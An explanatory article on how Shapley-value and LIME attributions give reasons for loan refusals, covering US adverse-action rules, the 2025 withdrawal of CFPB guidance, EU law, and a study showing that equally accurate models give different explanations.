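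We can try both on the additive version of the loan model, in which a missed payment adds 2 to the log odds of default and each of the other problems adds 1. Suppose that 60% of all applicants have missed a payment, 10% have a short history and 50% have high debt, independently of each other. The approved applicants closest to the threshold have just one problem, which is a short history for 10% of them and high debt for 90%. These are our applicant's shortfalls:

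| Comparison group | Missed payment | Short history | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants closest to the threshold | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| All applicants | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The missed payment comes first in one row and the short history in the other. The lender can list all three problems, but with thirty inputs and room for four reasons, the choice of comparison group could determine which reasons the applicant sees.

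The commentary also accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to these. SHAP with marginal removal arguably qualifies, since it gives the same numbers for additive systems. The meaning of "similar" is less clear for a model with interactions, because no input has a fixed number of points to compare with an average.

Under a separate rule for automatic denials, a lender whose method refuses anyone with a particular negative factor must name that factor when it refuses an applicant for it. A missed payment seems to be such a factor in the original loan model, because it is enough for a refusal whatever the other inputs are. A lender that changed one input at a time would get zero for all three inputs and might overlook the missed payment.

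Lenders sometimes also use a score from a credit bureau. Another law may require them to disclose the main factors behind that score, but under the commentary this doesn't replace giving the reasons for their own decision.

### What happened to the guidance on complex algorithms

In its former guidance, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. In a footnote, the bureau described methods that explain a model after training as approximations, said that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, and warned that this might be impossible for some models.

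Under a second circular, lenders could not rely on a reason from the checklists in the bureau's sample forms if it didn't accurately describe why they had refused someone (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence*, 2023).

CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, when the bureau withdrew 67 documents. CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives general reasons, including the cost of compliance and a plan to reduce enforcement, but doesn't discuss either circular separately. It describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

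ECOA, Regulation B and its commentary, on which both circulars relied heavily, still require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons. The withdrawal removed the bureau's explicit statement that a complicated model is no excuse, and lenders probably face less risk of enforcement by the bureau. In its notice, the bureau points out that other federal agencies and the states have overlapping powers.

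The validation required in the footnote is still sensible, but it suits some methods better than others. LIME's surrogate is an approximation, and a lender can measure how well it fits the model. Exact Shapley values don't approximate the model in that sense. A lender can check for sampling error and confirm that the model uses every factor named in the letter, but no test can show that 2/3 is the only correct share for a missed payment.

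In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) that a person subject to an automated credit assessment can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula doesn't meet this duty. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. That is closer to a list of changes that would have altered the result than to a Shapley value. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides for explanations of an AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions and of the main elements of those decisions. Neither the ruling nor the article prescribes an attribution method.

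### Accurate models that give different reasons

Even if a lender fixes the method and the reference, the reasons depend on which model it chose. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. The models' average accuracies ranged from 79% to 83%. The study compared their SHAP values only for cases where all five models made the same prediction, about 68% of the test data.

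| Result | All pairs of models | Tree-based model and logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| At least one of the top three inputs differs | 76.8% | 87.6% |

The figures for the top three inputs come from 20 of the datasets. They make the disagreement look larger than it is, because a pair counts as different even if two of the three inputs match, and the third input can easily change when several have similar attribution values. Only 8.0% of pairs had no top-three input in common. With 20 inputs, two random top-three lists would have none in common about 60% of the time.

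The differences can still matter a great deal. A tree-based model and a logistic regression made the same predictions for 200 people in the Adult income data, but the main inputs were mostly marital status, relationship and occupation for the tree-based model, and education, sex and age for the logistic regression. An auditor who looked only at the top three inputs would suspect only the logistic regression of relying on sex.

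Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to the type of model. Trees can represent interactions between inputs, whereas a plain logistic regression adds up separate contributions. This is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of model type. It used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the regression, so differences in the removal rule or the output scale may have contributed. With LIME used for all the models on five of the datasets, the average correlation was 0.66 between two tree-based models and 0.58 between a tree-based model and the regression. This gap of 0.08 is much smaller than the 0.26 found with SHAP.

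Another experiment compared two XGBoost models (a popular tree-based method) trained on the same data with different random seeds. Their explanations matched perfectly, which the paper treats as proof that randomness in training plays no part. More likely, the two models were identical because the seed has no effect under XGBoost's default settings. For neural networks, where the seed does matter, the rank correlation between two models' explanations was below 0.5 in 34% of comparisons.

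The models also agreed less than the paper's term "prediction-equivalent" suggests. They made the same yes-or-no prediction for the selected cases, but they could give different probabilities, and at least one of the five disagreed with the others on nearly a third of the test data. Models that behave differently on other cases should have different Shapley values, because marginal removal involves running them on many altered cases.

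The reason a lender gives a refused applicant describes that lender's model, and another good model might refuse her mainly for a different reason. Two banks could truthfully give her different reasons without breaking the US rules, which require each lender to state the factors it actually scored. When a lender chooses between equally accurate models, it also chooses what it will tell the people it refuses and what they will have to change. If it replaces the model before an applicant reapplies, she may follow its earlier advice and be refused again.

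The paper proposes scoring each explanation's reliability by the average rank correlation between the SHAP values of several models that make the same prediction. When the score is below 0.5, the paper recommends against presenting any one explanation as definitive and suggests sending the case to a human reviewer. A low score is a good reason to avoid claims about what predicts default in general, but not to withhold the explanation of the model that made the decision, because the other models had no part in the refusal. The cutoffs also need testing on new data, since the study chose and evaluated them on the same datasets.

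### What a report should disclose

Whoever controls a model can influence its attributions, so an outside auditor needs access to both the lender's list of reasons and the model that made the decision.

Sarpong and Commey argue that anyone who publishes an attribution should state the assumptions behind it, which they group into five choices. Three are the value function, the reference and how the method alters cases. The other two apply mainly to methods that follow gradients or pass credit through a network. A report used to assign credit or blame should also state the question, the exact model and what happened when the analyst tested changes directly. Here is a complete entry for the loan refusal.

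| What to disclose | Entry for the loan refusal |
|---|---|
| Question | Why did the model refuse her and approve the reference applicant? |
| Model | The version that made the decision, with its date |
| Output explained | The decision, with 1 for refusal and 0 for approval |
| Inputs | Missed payment, short history and high debt, each yes or no |
| Reference | One approved applicant with none of the problems, chosen before the calculation |
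| Removal | Replacement with the reference applicant's values |
| Weighting | Shapley value |
| Sampling error | None, since the analyst ran all eight combinations |
| Result | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Result with a second reference | 1/2, 0, 1/2 against an approved applicant with a short history |
| Changes tested | No single change reverses the refusal; clearing the missed payment and fixing either other problem does |
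| Analyst | The lender's own staff, with full control of the model |

A report that uses LIME would give the kernel width, the penalty and the limit on the number of inputs instead of the Shapley value. If the analyst used sampling, the report should include the number of model runs and how much the results varied between seeds. An auditor investigating discrimination would add each group's approval rate and name any protected characteristics that the model doesn't receive.

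The applicant needs much less than this. In its letter, the lender could give the missed payment, the short credit history and the high debt as the reasons, and add that she would have got the loan if she had not missed the payment and had either a longer credit history or less debt.
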